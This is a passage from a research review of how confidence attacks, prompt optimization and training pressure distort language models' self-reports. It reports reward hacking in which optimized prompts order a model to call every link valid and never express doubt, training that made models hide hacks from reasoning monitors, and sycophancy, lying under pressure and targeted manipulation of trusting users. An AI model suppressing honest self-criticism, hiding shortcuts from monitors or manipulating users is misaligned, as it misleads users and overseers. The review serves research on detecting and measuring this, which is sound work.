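The scoring rules could also exaggerate the fall in confidence. If the software can't find an answer in a reply, it records "none of the above", and if it can't find a confidence figure, it records 25% on a four-option question. If a string made a little under half the replies unreadable, that alone would produce a fall of 29.5 points. Obadinma and Zhu say unreadable replies are rare but don't give a count.

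Llama's results on StrategyQA are more believable. When Llama reasoned step by step, the evolved words lowered its confidence by 24.7 points, compared with 3.1 for random words. The evolved words changed 21% of its right answers, compared with 12% for random words.

GPT-3.5 provides the clearest evidence that the evolved sentences can lower stated confidence while leaving most answers unchanged. They lowered its confidence by 6.7 points on average, but changed barely more of its correct answers than random words did. The largest drop, 16.7 points, came on StrategyQA when the model stated its confidence for each step. Its confidence changed on 88.5% of the questions, while its answer changed on only 5% of those it had got right and 22% of those it had got wrong. Neither garbling nor changed answers can explain most of this effect. Sentences evolved on TruthfulQA also worked on other subjects,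 lowering confidence by 9.3 points on StrategyQA and 5.6 on the medical questions, compared with 8.2 on TruthfulQA itself.

A fixed text that contains nothing about the question can lower stated confidence while leaving most answers unchanged. It is less clear that the reports became less accurate. GPT-3.5's percentages imply that it got about 64% of the TruthfulQA questions right, but it stated about 94% confidence when asked for it immediately. In that setup, the evolved sentences lowered its confidence by nine points, to about 85%, and its accuracy can't have fallen by more than about one point. The attack therefore almost certainly brought average confidence closer to average accuracy. An instruction to "report 70%" would bring the same easy gain. Obadinma and Zhu published no calibration figures for the strings and no AUROC for any attack, so their results don't show whether the ranking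 of answers by confidence got worse.

When the random-edit search altered the system prompt, Llama's average confidence on StrategyQA with step-by-step reasoning fell by 40.6 points. On the questions where confidence fell, it averaged 35% or less after the attack. These figures can't be sensible probabilities, because a model that gives its true-or-false answer less than a 50% chance should give the other answer. The edits may have scrambled the instructions for stating confidence, but even without an attack, Llama's confidence on these questions already averaged only 43% when it was asked for an answer and a confidence figure together.

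The searches also look inefficient compared with a plain request. Obadinma and Zhu added a sentence that openly asked for a low confidence score. It lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence from about 94% to 32% when placed after the question, and to 66% when placed in the system prompt. The searches used tens of thousands of calls and had a weaker effect than this one sentence, which suggests that an optimizer free to write any text would settle on something close to an instruction.

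### Defenses

These strings are harder for a defense to catch when they look natural. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, caught at least 86% of the prompts with evolved words in every test on Llama-3-8B. It caught fewer than half of the prompts with evolved sentences in eight of nine tests. For GPT-3.5, Obadinma and Zhu had GPT-4 check each prompt for gibberish or attempts to influence confidence. GPT-4 never flagged more than 24% of the successful attacks, and in one test it flagged 19% of the clean prompts.

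Paraphrasing the system prompt to break up a carefully chosen string did not reliably restore the original confidence. Across tests on clean prompts, which contained no attack, paraphrasing changed average confidence by anywhere from a 25-point increase to a 21-point decrease, both larger than the biggest effect of the evolved sentences on GPT-3.5. *Calibration Is Not Enough* likewise found models of 32 billion parameters or fewer less stable under rewording. With swings this large, paraphrasing an intermediary's text would reveal little without a baseline from the same model.

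Asking for confidence in a separate prompt, without telling the model that the answer was its own, wasn't a dependable defense either. Attacks on the question still lowered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence by 8.6 points on average, and GPT-3.5's by 2.8.

### Do newer models share the weakness?

GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B are far behind current models, and nobody seems to have repeated the attack on a 2026 model. The closest recent work aims instead to improve uncertainty estimates. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) applied jailbreak-style changes to harmless questions, such as adding random characters or drawing a word in text symbols. They tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. Compared with repeating the original question, their best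 method cut calibration error by 15.8% and the Brier score by 4.8%. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers too uniform, and that a disruptive prompt restores some of the lost variety.

The disruption made confidence more accurate, which supports the garbled-question objection on newer models. But Biéchy and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between answers rather than by a figure the model writes down, and they weren't searching for the lowest value.

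Other work shows that irrelevant text still has some influence. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), gibberish significantly shifted GPT-5.2's moral choices in one of six comparisons. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant context changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most about two points, but that such averages hide changes in individual answers. Anyone repeating the confidence attack would therefore have to track each answer, even if overall accuracy looked stable.

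Prompt details still concern people who measure confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes trying several sample confidence scores before choosing which to put in the prompt. A reasonable but untested guess is that strings of odd words have less effect on current models, and that plain requests still work because developers train models to follow instructions.

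### If the reward were for higher confidence

Obadinma and Zhu didn't search for text that raises confidence. They expected less room for such attacks because the models were already confident. GPT-3.5's stated confidence, for example, was 94%, so it could rise by only six percentage points.

Their test of plain phrases suggests that stated confidence is easy to push close to 100%. When they added a phrase asserting complete confidence after the question, GPT-3.5's average rose to between 97% and 100% for all four ways of asking for its confidence. The average had been 69% when the model gave a figure for each step. The phrase also changed between 7% and 20% of the right answers. It had much less effect in the system prompt, where it left the step-by-step average at about 70%. An intermediary rewarded for higher confidence might therefore succeed with plain wording if it can put that wording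 where the target model treats it as part of the request.

Raising confidence could also do more damage than lowering it. A phrase that pushes every answer to 100% erases the ranking that shows a user which answers have the lowest confidence, while one that takes ten points off every answer preserves it. Confidence is easiest to raise on answers where the model had hedged, which is also where a useful warning is most likely to be.

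An intermediary can also raise confidence honestly, by supplying knowledge that the target model lacks or correcting its reasoning. Similarly, a search for lower confidence can make the question harder, though this is less helpful. The attacks can't show which method a trained intermediary would learn. But a confident phrase is short and works on almost any question, while real help has to be worked out each time, so a reward that ignores correctness does little to favor real help.

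## Optimized instructions that suppress a model's self-criticism

Confident wording can raise a reward even when nobody intended to reward confidence. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll had a target model solve word puzzles and criticize its own solutions. The reward was for the solutions, but the grader also read the criticism, so pointing out a flaw could lower the score. An automatic search rewrote the target model's instructions to raise the reward, and in some runs it ended with instructions to stop finding fault.

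### A puzzle that penalizes candor

In the Word Chain puzzle, the model must connect a start word to an end word using as few words as possible. Each neighboring pair has to belong to the same set phrase, as FAST and FOOD do. The model then names the phrases and lists as many reasons as it can why each might be invalid. For DEEP and NOWHERE, a candid response might give DEEP, DOWN, NOWHERE with the caveat that "down nowhere" isn't a standard phrase. A less candid response might give DEEP, IN, NOWHERE and conclude that both links are fine.

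GPT-5-mini graded the links after reading the whole response. If it rejected any link, the response scored zero. Otherwise a two-word chain scored 1, a three-word chain 0.9, a four-word chain 0.8, and so on. Because every link must pass, modest effects on the grader's opinion of each link compound. Suppose the grader accepts a doubtful link 80% of the time when the response praises it and 50% of the time when the response lists its flaws. A three-word chain with two such links would score 0.58 on average with the praise and 0.23 with the criticism.

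Biddulph and Carroll measured what they actually wanted with a separate score, the *true reward*, which the search did not use. Half of it is the same grader's score for the response with all commentary removed. The other half is 1 if the response contains at least one criticism of its own chain that it doesn't immediately retract, and 0 otherwise. They count a response with no such criticism as a hack.

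This second half checks whether criticism is present, not whether it is correct. A model would pass if it attached "this phrase might not be widely recognized" to every link, but fail if it found a perfect chain and honestly reported nothing wrong with it. Optimizing a prompt for the true reward might therefore produce a stock disclaimer on every answer, which would be no more informative to the user than stock praise.

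### How GEPA arrives at the instruction

The search procedure was GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025) as a prompt optimizer that needs far fewer trial runs than reinforcement learning. It works on the target model's system prompt, which a second model, the *optimizer*, rewrites. In Biddulph and Carroll's version, a run goes like this:

1. GEPA starts a pool of candidate prompts that contains a single seed prompt.
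2. It picks a prompt from the pool, and the target model answers ten training puzzles with it.
3. The optimizer reads the prompt, the puzzles, the target model's responses and their scores, and writes a new prompt.
4. The target model tries the same ten puzzles again with the new prompt. If the average score rises, GEPA tests the prompt on 50 validation puzzles and adds it to the pool. If not, GEPA discards it.
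5. GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite from the *Pareto frontier*, which here means the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation puzzle.

GEPA picks prompts in proportion to the number of puzzles they are best on, so a prompt that leads on 30 puzzles is three times as likely to be picked next as one that leads on ten. A prompt that comes second on all 50 is never picked. This lets the optimizer build on specialized prompts instead of spending the whole budget on one early success. The run ends after 1,000 scored responses, and GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If every response in steps 2 and 4 counts toward that budget, a run can fit between 13 and 47 rewrites.

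The optimizer can find the weakness without knowing how the grader works. In a batch of ten responses, those that call a link questionable will tend to score zero, while some equally weak chains with cheerful commentary will score 0.9. The optimizer's own instructions also push it toward a blanket rule. It is told that its advice should help on many tasks, that no puzzle will come up again, and that shorter prompts are better. Knowing a good phrase with INVEST doesn't help with the next puzzle, but an order to declare every link valid fits in one line and applies to every puzzle.

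Sampling noise probably favors blanket rules too. If half the responses score 0.9 and half score zero, the average score has a standard error of about 0.14 over ten puzzles and about 0.06 over 50. This noise would often hide the gain from slightly better puzzle-solving advice, but a trick that sways the grader on every puzzle would produce a gain large enough to detect.

### What the searches produced

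The target model was the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each served as the optimizer for three runs in every condition. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also trained Qwen's weights by reinforcement learning on the same reward, which took 20 to 160 times as many responses as optimizing the instructions, depending on the task.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the Word Chain prompt with the highest reward. The prompt contains the scoring scale for chains of different lengths, a list of useful connecting words such as "the" and "of", and a template in which the critique of each link already begins with "Valid." It ends with instructions to state confidently that each link is valid and to "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." With this prompt, 92% of the target model's responses contained no plain criticism of their own chain.

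The published scores make it possible to estimate how much the reassurance itself was worth. The prompt's reward was 0.63 and its true reward 0.24. Since 8% of responses contained real criticism, the stripped-down score $q$ must satisfy

$$0.24 = \frac{q + 0.08}{2},$$

which gives $q \approx 0.40$. The chains thus earned about 0.63 when the grader could read the target model's assurances and about 0.40 when it couldn't. A valid three-word chain earns 0.9, so the same grader probably rejected more than half of the chains once the commentary was gone. The target model had found no fault in nearly all of them. That is distortion in a fairly pure form, because a critique section that contains "Valid" for every link can't help a reader find the bad ones. How much the original critiques would have helped is unknown, since nobody checked whether they singled out the bad links either.

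This was the best of many prompts, and the typical result was weaker. In runs without help from a trained model, the target model omitted self-criticism in 47% of responses on average, but this varied a lot between runs.

Biddulph and Carroll used the Qwen model they had trained by reinforcement learning as a *teacher*. For each training puzzle, the optimizer saw the teacher's response and score beside the target model's own. This raised the final Word Chain reward by 0.177, one of only two effects in the study that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The optimizer could now copy a high-scoring style instead of finding one by chance. Part of the gain may also come from better chains, because the teacher's responses show which links score well.

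Oddly, showing the optimizer the teacher's written reasoning as well seemed to undo much of the gain, lowering the reward by 0.112, although this effect wasn't significant after correction. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that the reasoning confused the optimizer. Suppressed self-criticism is visible in the response, so the reasoning may have added little information.

### Reading the strategy in the prompt

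Biddulph and Carroll's main claim is that a strategy learned in an optimized prompt is easier to catch than one learned in a model's weights. To test it, they had GPT-5 look for a stated intention to hack, either in the optimized prompt or in the trained model's written reasoning, and counted only cases where the model did hack. GPT-5 found the intention 93% of the time for Word Chain prompts that often led to hacking, taken from runs where they told the optimizer to look for hacks, but only 1% of the time for trained models that hacked equally often. The trained models could leave out criticism without planning to, so they didn't need to mention a plan in their reasoning.

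The 1% figure is probably too low. Biddulph and Carroll repeated part of the check with Claude Opus 5, which found a stated hack in 35 of 181 samples of Word Chain reasoning and 14 of 63 prompts, none of which GPT-5 had flagged. They estimate that the gap between prompts and reasoning would remain after accounting for these misses. The results depend heavily on what counts as a stated hack. A plan to call every link valid counts, but reasoning in which the model concludes that a link is valid does not.

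False alarms were rare. GPT-5 flagged 31 of 99 Word Chain prompts, and about 27 of the 31 caused hacks in at least 40% of responses. It flagged two of the 39 prompts that caused hacks in at most 20% of responses.

The other two tasks don't involve self-criticism, but they show how far the contrast extends. In Hinted MMLU, half of a set of multiple-choice questions include a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model is rewarded for following it. For example, a snippet of code above a question about the father of Zeus marks Apollo as correct. The best prompt for each of the six kinds of hint led the target model to the wrong answer on 94% to 100% of the hinted questions. Nearly all the optimized prompts described the trick openly, for instance by telling the model to copy any letter found in an answer tag. The trained models' reasoning often mentioned the hint as well. Qwen tended to do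 that even before training, so prompts have their smallest advantage on this task.

The more disturbing task is Targeted Sycophancy (sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the person it is talking to seems to want). A user asks whether a delusional idea is true, and notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The task rewards agreeing with trusting users and giving skeptical ones a sensible reply. The best prompt sorts users into believers and skeptics and assigns each group a strategy. With this prompt, the target model endorsed 92% of the trusting users' delusions. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, those that hacked most showed some sign of the strategy in their reasoning about 45% of the time by GPT-5's count, or perhaps 75% by Claude Opus 5's. They very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust.

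### Deleting the instruction

A strategy stored in a prompt can also be edited out. Biddulph and Carroll call this *sanitization*, and used Gemini 3 Pro as a stand-in for a human reader to do it. They gave it either a description of the specific hack to remove, such as withholding negative comments about one's own answer, or only a general definition of exploiting flaws in the scoring. The last column of the table is estimated in the same way as the estimate above.

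| Word Chain prompt | Responses without self-criticism | True reward | Chain score without commentary (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote it | 47% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| After removing the described hack | 25% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| After removing "any exploit" | 43% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Deleting the described hack nearly halved the share of responses without criticism. The chains themselves stayed about as good as before, so almost all of the improvement in true reward came from the return of criticism. This fits the view that the deleted lines had changed the self-report without contributing to the task.

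The general definition barely worked here. Gemini left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't seen that every user asks for a critique, and without that context such a line looks like a preference about format. In the other two tasks, where the instructions involved copying planted answers or endorsing delusions, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. People who read prompts to catch distorted self-reports may find it harder to recognize an instruction that makes a model less forthcoming than one that makes it plainly wrong.

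Even the specific description left 25% of responses without criticism. One published example suggests why. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a prompt that required the critique section to state that the two words are adjacent in the phrase and confirm that no words were skipped, which looks diligent but raises no doubts. Sanitization removed that section but kept the rest of the response format, which has a line for the chain and a line for the phrases but no place for criticism. A target model that follows the format closely will still leave criticism out. The sanitized prompt also kept the advice that ordinary word pairs such as "the car" are acceptable and score well, although the user's definition of a set phrase excludes them. Biddulph and Carroll defined each hack narrowly to keep its boundary clear, so sanitization leaves exploits outside the definition in place.

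Biddulph and Carroll also used a procedure that gives better evidence of which lines matter. They split prompts into segments, had Gemini propose sets of segments to remove, and measured the reward of the remaining text. This shortened Claude's Word Chain prompt from 1,787 characters to 663, and its reward rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65. The shorter prompt lost the scoring scale and most of the puzzle-solving advice but kept the template of "Valid" links and the order never to express doubt. Deleting parts of an intermediary's text and measuring again is a standard test for distortion, and here it suggests that the assurances earned much of the reward.

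### When the prompt doesn't describe the hack

Three of the four conditions behind these results included a paragraph telling the optimizer to instruct the target model to do whatever raised the reward, ethical or not, and explaining that the setting was simulated. Biddulph and Carroll added it because the optimizers seemed reluctant to suggest hacks, probably due to their safety training. But an optimizer told to write hacks into prompts will usually do so, and the high detection rates could therefore be partly circular.

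Their plain runs, which lack that paragraph, are a fairer test of what an intermediary does unprompted. In Hinted MMLU, the two kinds of run looked nearly the same. In Word Chain, only one of the nine plain runs reached a hacking rate above 60%, and GPT-5 found the hack stated in that run's prompts 32% of the time, compared with 93% for prompts written with the paragraph. Biddulph and Carroll point out that 32% is still far above the 1% for trained reasoning, but one run is a weak basis for any comparison. The plain runs suggest that a well-behaved frontier model usually won't write instructions that suppress self-criticism within a few dozen rewrites, and that when it does, the prompt may state the hack less openly.

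Some prompts suppressed self-criticism without mentioning it. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the user asked the model to judge its links with a "ruthlessly critical eye", and GEPA sometimes produced a prompt that told the model never to use a weak link and always to make its chain three words long. When no strong three-word chain exists, the model can't follow both instructions. It would usually give a three-word chain with a weak link and not mention the weakness, perhaps to look as if it had followed both. Each instruction is reasonable by itself, and a reader searching the prompt for orders to hide flaws would find none.

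Framing had a similar effect in the other tasks. Describing the target model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often. A list of suggested jargon, including "Quantum" and "RFID", led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. These cases were rare, and most were remnants that sanitization had missed. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would find such lines odd and remove them. That seems right for the list of jargon but less convincing for the two conflicting instructions, which would look like ordinary quality control to anyone who hadn't seen the target model's responses change.

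Another problem with the earlier version of Word Chain was that the target model rarely criticized itself under any system prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll replaced it. The reward still favored answers without self-criticism, but the optimizer didn't need to add instructions to suppress it, and a monitor reading the prompts would have found them clean. In general, an optimized prompt will mention a hack only if the target model does it less often than the reward favors, so a clean prompt is weak evidence that the model is candid. It is more useful to compare the target model's self-criticism with the actual quality of its answers, before and after optimization.

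These results also depend on how one fairly small model, Qwen, resolves conflicts between its instructions. In Word Chain, the user asks for criticism and the system prompt forbids it, and Qwen mostly followed the system prompt. It did so less consistently in the version of Hinted MMLU that hints at an answer by showing a fake earlier reply, where the user's message asks Qwen not to anchor on the previous response. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted that request, one prompt's average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. A target model that gave more weight to the user's request would be harder to silence through its system prompt.

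This kind of search produces readable prompts, but other kinds of optimization may not. GEPA leaves the optimizer's weights unchanged, so its prompts come from a model that writes ordinary instructions and isn't trained to write anything else. Searches that follow gradients or swap individual words can produce effective prompts that make no sense to a reader, like the strings of uncertainty-related words that lowered Llama's stated confidence. Trained advisors fall between the two. Their text is fluent, but the reward shapes their weights directly and favors whatever wording works, whether or not a reader can tell why. Training might also reduce the reluctance that kept most of the plain runs from finding the hack. Nobody seems to have trained an advisor on Word Chain, which would be a natural next experiment.

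### Pressure on written reasoning

A report can lose its candor in the same way without an intermediary, if training puts pressure on the model that writes it. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

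During training, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, but it did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so that pressure is the likely cause of the drop.

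The 61% drop in hacking vocabulary measures something different from the other figures. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell from 89 to 80, a drop of only about a tenth. The model may have used fewer or vaguer words for the hacks it still acknowledged. A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have recorded a large improvement.

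As in Word Chain, honest statements in Google's case became rarer during optimization, while what they described stayed the same or got worse. The cases differ in where the change is stored, which matters in practice. GEPA's changes are in a prompt that a person can read, shorten or delete, and the target model's weights don't change. Google's training changed the model itself and put pressure on the written reasoning that might have revealed the change. Google could see the effect because it had measures of hacking that didn't rely on the model's own account.

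*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalizing a model only for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning. This could also have happened in Word Chain, where reinforcement learning penalized self-criticism in the response but not in the reasoning. If so, the trained models hardly mentioned the hack in their reasoning partly because training had discouraged them from discussing flaws anywhere, and not only because the hack was too simple to need a plan.

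## Sycophancy and pressure as ways to change a report

An intermediary can change a report with a sentence as ordinary as "I think the answer is C." Language models often agree with a speaker, defer to a claimed expert or back down when someone questions them. Such sentences would pass a perplexity filter and look normal to a person reading the prompt. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models in earlier experiments reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

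But good advice should change a report too. A model that never changed its reports would look free of sycophancy, and it would also keep all its mistakes. We can't call a change excessive without knowing how large it should have been.

### How far confidence ought to move

Suppose a target model has 80% confidence in answer A on a question with two options, and this confidence is justified. An adviser who is right with probability $a$ then says the answer is B. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on A by the chance that the adviser says B when A is right, divided by the chance that the adviser says B when B is right. If $p$ is the confidence in A before the advice and $p'$ the confidence after it,

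$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The model starts with 80% confidence in A, or odds of 4 to 1. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time favors B, the odds on A should fall to 4 to 9, or 31% confidence, and the model should switch to B. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, confidence in A should fall to 73%, and the model should keep its answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence in A if the adviser says A | Confidence in A if the adviser says B |
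|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 73% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

If the 60% adviser says B and the model's confidence in A drops from 80% to 60%, the odds on A fall from 4 to 1.5. That would be the right response to an adviser with 73% accuracy, so the model has trusted this adviser too much. The difference between 73% and 60% measures how much. The calculation has to track confidence in the same option throughout. After the 90% adviser says B, a sensible model's confidence in A falls from 80% to 31%, but its confidence in its *current* answer falls only to 69%, because that answer is now B.

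Average confidence provides another check. The 60% adviser will agree with this model on 56% of such questions, raising its confidence to 86%, and disagree on the other 44%, lowering it to 73%. The average is still 80%. Real advice therefore leaves average confidence in the first answer unchanged if that confidence was justified. If an intermediary's text lowers a well-calibrated model's confidence on nearly every question, the model isn't responding to evidence about individual answers. If the model is overconfident, a drop in average confidence may be warranted, but an instruction to "report 70%" can produce the same correction.

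*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that even a perfectly Bayesian reasoner goes wrong by treating examples chosen to fit a hypothesis as if they were a fair sample. An intermediary rewarded for lowering the target model's confidence could mention only the true facts that count against an answer. The target might weigh each fact correctly and still end up far too unsure. Only a comparison with the right answers would reveal the problem.

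### Advice from a fictitious model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. It said that this adviser had given the same answer or the opposite one, or it withheld the adviser's answer. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could set its accuracy and answer freely. The second prompt also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, the main model, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The researchers computed confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two answer letters, not from a figure it wrote.

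A Bayesian would switch answers only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row matters most because an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. In the example above, a shift 2.58 times too large would take confidence in A from 80% to 61% after the 60% adviser's objection. The same multiple is impossible with the 90% adviser, since even a fall to zero would be only 1.6 times the correct shift. When confidence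 starts at 80%, an excess this large has to come from weaker advisers.

Displaying the first answer had the opposite effect, lowering the rate of switching after opposing advice from 85% to 39%. With no advice, seeing its own answer left Gemma's confidence 21 points higher than it should have been. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to a different model.

An intermediary could use both biases without knowing anything about the question. To lower confidence, it could leave out the target model's first answer and report that someone disagrees. To raise confidence, it could repeat that answer and identify it as the target model's own. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed the same two biases, but all of these models are now old.

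### Stated confidence after another speaker

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured the confidence figure that a model writes, and separated the effect of how a user responds from the effect of any answer the user supplies. After a short factual question, the user asked the model to answer again, agreed with it, or told it that it was wrong and gave either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Supplying an answer is what changed the model's answers. Across the full-size models and datasets in the main analysis, supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as agreeing or asking again. Tran also followed 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked the same question a second time. Asking more times corrected two of them and starting a fresh chat corrected none, but stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%.

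Qwen's stated confidence, by contrast, fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only asked again and accuracy stayed flat, or when the user had supplied the right answer and accuracy rose. Because the model was initially overconfident, one extra message from the user reduced its calibration error. An intermediary rewarded for calibration could therefore increase its reward just by lengthening the conversation. Tran found this mostly in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so the effect may not occur in other models.

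In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) also used stated probabilities, but about uncertain matters such as how a negotiation would end. They compared a plain question with one that mentioned a named third party's opinion and one in which the user stated that opinion as their own. The user's opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 0.15 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 54%. It moved those of the tiny Llama 3.2 1B by 1.16, enough to raise it from 50% to 76%. For Claude, slightly more than half of the shift also appeared when the opinion was the third party's, so only the rest depended on whose opinion it was.

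Atwell and colleagues then asked each model for the separate probabilities that Bayes' rule needs and checked whether its final figure followed from them. This check doesn't require right answers, so it is useful for self-reports that nobody can grade. However, their calculation gives the speaker's opinion no weight as evidence, so deferring to a knowledgeable user counts as an error. They also report that agreeing with the user increases error when a model had already moved too far. This must be true, because they selected cases where the figure was too high and then rose further.

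### Doubt, authority and useful corrections

A challenge may reveal uncertainty if models change their answers mainly where they were already unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this by sampling each model's answer to a question 50 or 100 times and calling the model certain if every sample agreed. They then offered the model a new option, which was always wrong.

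| Model and subject | Switched when certain | Switched when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |

In economics, when GPT-5.4 switches its answer, that is a fair sign that it had been unsure, so an intermediary that gently questions answers could be eliciting useful information. In medical diagnosis, a switch is almost uninformative. The same wording can therefore elicit information in one subject and distort reports in another, and an average over both would hide this difference.

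Guo and colleagues describe switching despite certainty as "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training on human preferences. That attribution goes further than their evidence, since they didn't test models without that training. A model can also give the same wrong answer 50 times, in which case some openness to a new option is reasonable. Models were generally more likely to switch when the prompt attributed the new option to an authority, such as a panel of senior economists.

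Appeals to authority still work on much newer models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four recent models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models followed a user's bare opinion more often than an acquaintance's, but they followed a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool far more often than either. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. The models did use this distinction in a separate points game, so they probably weren't agreeing just to please the reader. An intermediary would therefore gain more influence by citing a professor than by flattering the target model, which has no way to check that the professor exists.

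Models that were more resistant to false claims were also more resistant to true ones. In one set of suggestions, half were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a source described as reliable. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. By the usual measure Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between an unsupported opinion and a reliable source. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

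Shapira and colleagues found a likely reason inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and references, while their general abilities barely changed. Using this method to make a target model harder to manipulate would also make it harder for a good intermediary to help.

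### Statements made under pressure

Pressure can also change what a model says without giving it any reason to change its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 cases. Each case pairs a factual proposition, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a motive to misstate it, such as a request to write publicity for a client.

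The researchers first establish what they call the model's belief by asking about the proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask related questions to check that the answers are consistent. A judge model then extracts the claim the model makes under pressure. If the claim contradicts a consistent belief, it counts as a lie. Suppose a model always gives the poverty rate as 9% when asked neutrally. The real figure was 11.4%, so the model is wrong, but it is lying only if it writes a different figure in the publicity, such as 4%. MASK separates dishonesty from ignorance by comparing the claim with the model's belief, not with the correct figure.

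In early 2025, the share of cases in which models lied ran from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private cases, now lists honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95%, and an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56%. These scores count evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief as honest, and together these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that scores 95% is therefore plainly honest in perhaps 60% to 70% of cases. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results from seven newer models. Most continue the old pattern of higher accuracy without more honesty, but two are far more honest than their scale would predict.

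In one check, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role after it had responded under pressure and asked whether its previous answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. Removing the pressure was enough to produce fairly accurate reports, although this figure doesn't separate missed lies from false admissions.

An experimenter could test an intermediary with the same comparison, asking the target model for its confidence once neutrally and once with the intermediary's text. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present new evidence, because a model may reasonably change its belief in response, but an intermediary's text will often combine evidence with pressure. The experimenter could separate the two by also testing a version of the text that keeps the facts but leaves out the opinions and claims of authority. If confidence falls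 from 80% to 50% with the full text but only to 78% with the facts alone, nearly all of the fall came from pressure.

### Learning whom to manipulate

An optimizer can also learn where pressure works. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

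Later work found that the tactic doesn't require changing a model's weights, since the optimized prompts in the Targeted Sycophancy task also sorted users by how easily they could be misled. Ordinary calibration checks may not detect that a model has become too agreeable. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model to agree with users raised its calibration error by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance.

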